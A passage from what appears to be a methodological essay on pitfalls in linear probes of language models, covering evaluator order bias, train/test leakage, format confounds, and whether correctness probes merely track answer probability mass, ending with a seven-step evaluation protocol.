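If the score is 1.5 with the preferred reply first and 1.0 with it second, the evaluator chooses whichever reply comes first. The content part of the score is only 0.25, and the order part is 1.25. Counting a pair as correct when the content part is positive removes the order bias.

The bias also made accuracy appear to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the data and then collapse to 62.4%, which Kirin had attributed to the learning rate. With both orders taken into account, accuracy instead rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%.

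A different mistake, leakage between training and test data, inflated the linear probe's accuracy to 84.5%, compared with 61.5% in the corrected version. Each pair produced two rows, the difference between the two hidden states and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin split the data by row, so a test row could be the negative of a training row. A linear probe without an offset that classifies one of these rows correctly will always classify the other correctly.

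Leakage can also lower a score. For the probe that judged one reply at a time, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. The partner came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to mislabel the test reply. Its score of 21.75% was the main evidence for Kirin's claim about comparisons, which Kirin has since withdrawn. When the data was split by pair, the probe scored above chance.

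### When the format gives away the label

Dividing the data correctly doesn't help if the label and the format always go together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B three kinds of reasoning problem, each from a different benchmark. A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it might have done so by detecting each benchmark's vocabulary or layout.

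Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. Each benchmark corresponds to one type of reasoning, so removing one removes the other. Afterwards, the average hidden state is practically the same for all three classes, whether the original difference came from format or from reasoning. Even a probe that detected the type of reasoning would have failed. The paper acknowledges that the method may remove genuine signal and suggests removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

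The study shows that its 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes. Better data would have allowed a real test. For example, Choo and colleagues wrote requests in families that share a scenario, with one request for each of the eight combinations of labels. Within a family, a probe can't predict the label from the topic.

### Do correctness probes only detect the likely answer?

Yu and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which is that a probe fitted to correctness may instead detect how likely the model is to give an answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They call the set of responses that lead to an answer its basin, and the total probability of those responses its mass. If a model can express "Paris" in ten ways, each with a probability of 6%, that answer has a mass of 60%.

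Models answer most questions correctly on many tests, so correct answers usually have more probability mass than wrong ones. To separate correctness from probability mass, Yu and colleagues fitted one correctness probe on questions where the correct answers had much more mass than the wrong ones, and another on questions where they had much less. They tested both probes on the same new questions and compared them with a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the first probe did better than the baseline and the second did worse.

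Probes were also fitted without any correct answers, by pairing wrong answers and labelling the one with more mass. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this probe ranked the correct answer first in 78.0% of new questions, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. So a probe can appear to detect correctness even when its labels contain only information about mass.

Steering Gemma-3-4B gave a similar result. A direction built to favour correct answers gave a larger increase to whichever answer already had more probability mass, even when that answer was wrong.

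These are good reasons to suspect correctness probes, but they do not show that such probes can detect only mass. In the second training set, the correct answer was always the less likely one, so a probe could follow either correctness or mass, as with the truthful and prescribed answers in Jayabahu's game. The probe followed mass, but this does not rule out a separate signal for correctness. Falling below the baseline also does not establish a reversal, because the baseline on ARC-Challenge was between 50% and 65%, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

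Gaps are evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. If a probe tracked probability mass perfectly and the model always gave its most likely answer, the probe's top-ranked answer would always match the model's. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer almost certainly has a mass below 1%, so this probe must have detected something other than mass, which it may have partly learned from its labels.

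Researchers can test a probe by comparing correct and wrong answers that have about the same probability mass. A probe that detects only mass will have an AUROC of about 0.5, while one that also detects correctness will score higher. They should estimate the mass from many samples or several option orders, since a single prompt can favour an answer because of its letter or position.

A choice probe should predict the answer that a model gives most often across many neutral prompts, so tracking probability mass is not a flaw in such a probe.

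### A short evaluation protocol

1. Before fitting, write down whether the labels stand for correct answers, the model's choices, instructions or planted states, and limit the conclusion to that.
2. Divide the data by pair or question, and keep some templates and subjects entirely for the test. Show paired options in both orders.
3. Check that the method finds a planted state and falls to chance when the state is absent or the labels are shuffled.
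4. Fit a text classifier and a threshold on the logit margin to the same training data. Report how much the hidden states add to the two combined.
5. Test cases in which the intended label conflicts with the prescribed answer, the format or the answer's mass, including answers the model wrote itself.
6. Choose the threshold on separate data. Report the AUROC, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower, the four-way table, and the share of flags that would be right at the expected rate of gaps.
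7. For a sample of flagged cases, ask the model the same question many times without the suspected pressure. Describe the gap as a hidden preference only if those choices agree with the probe, and use steering before claiming that the probe's direction affects the answer.
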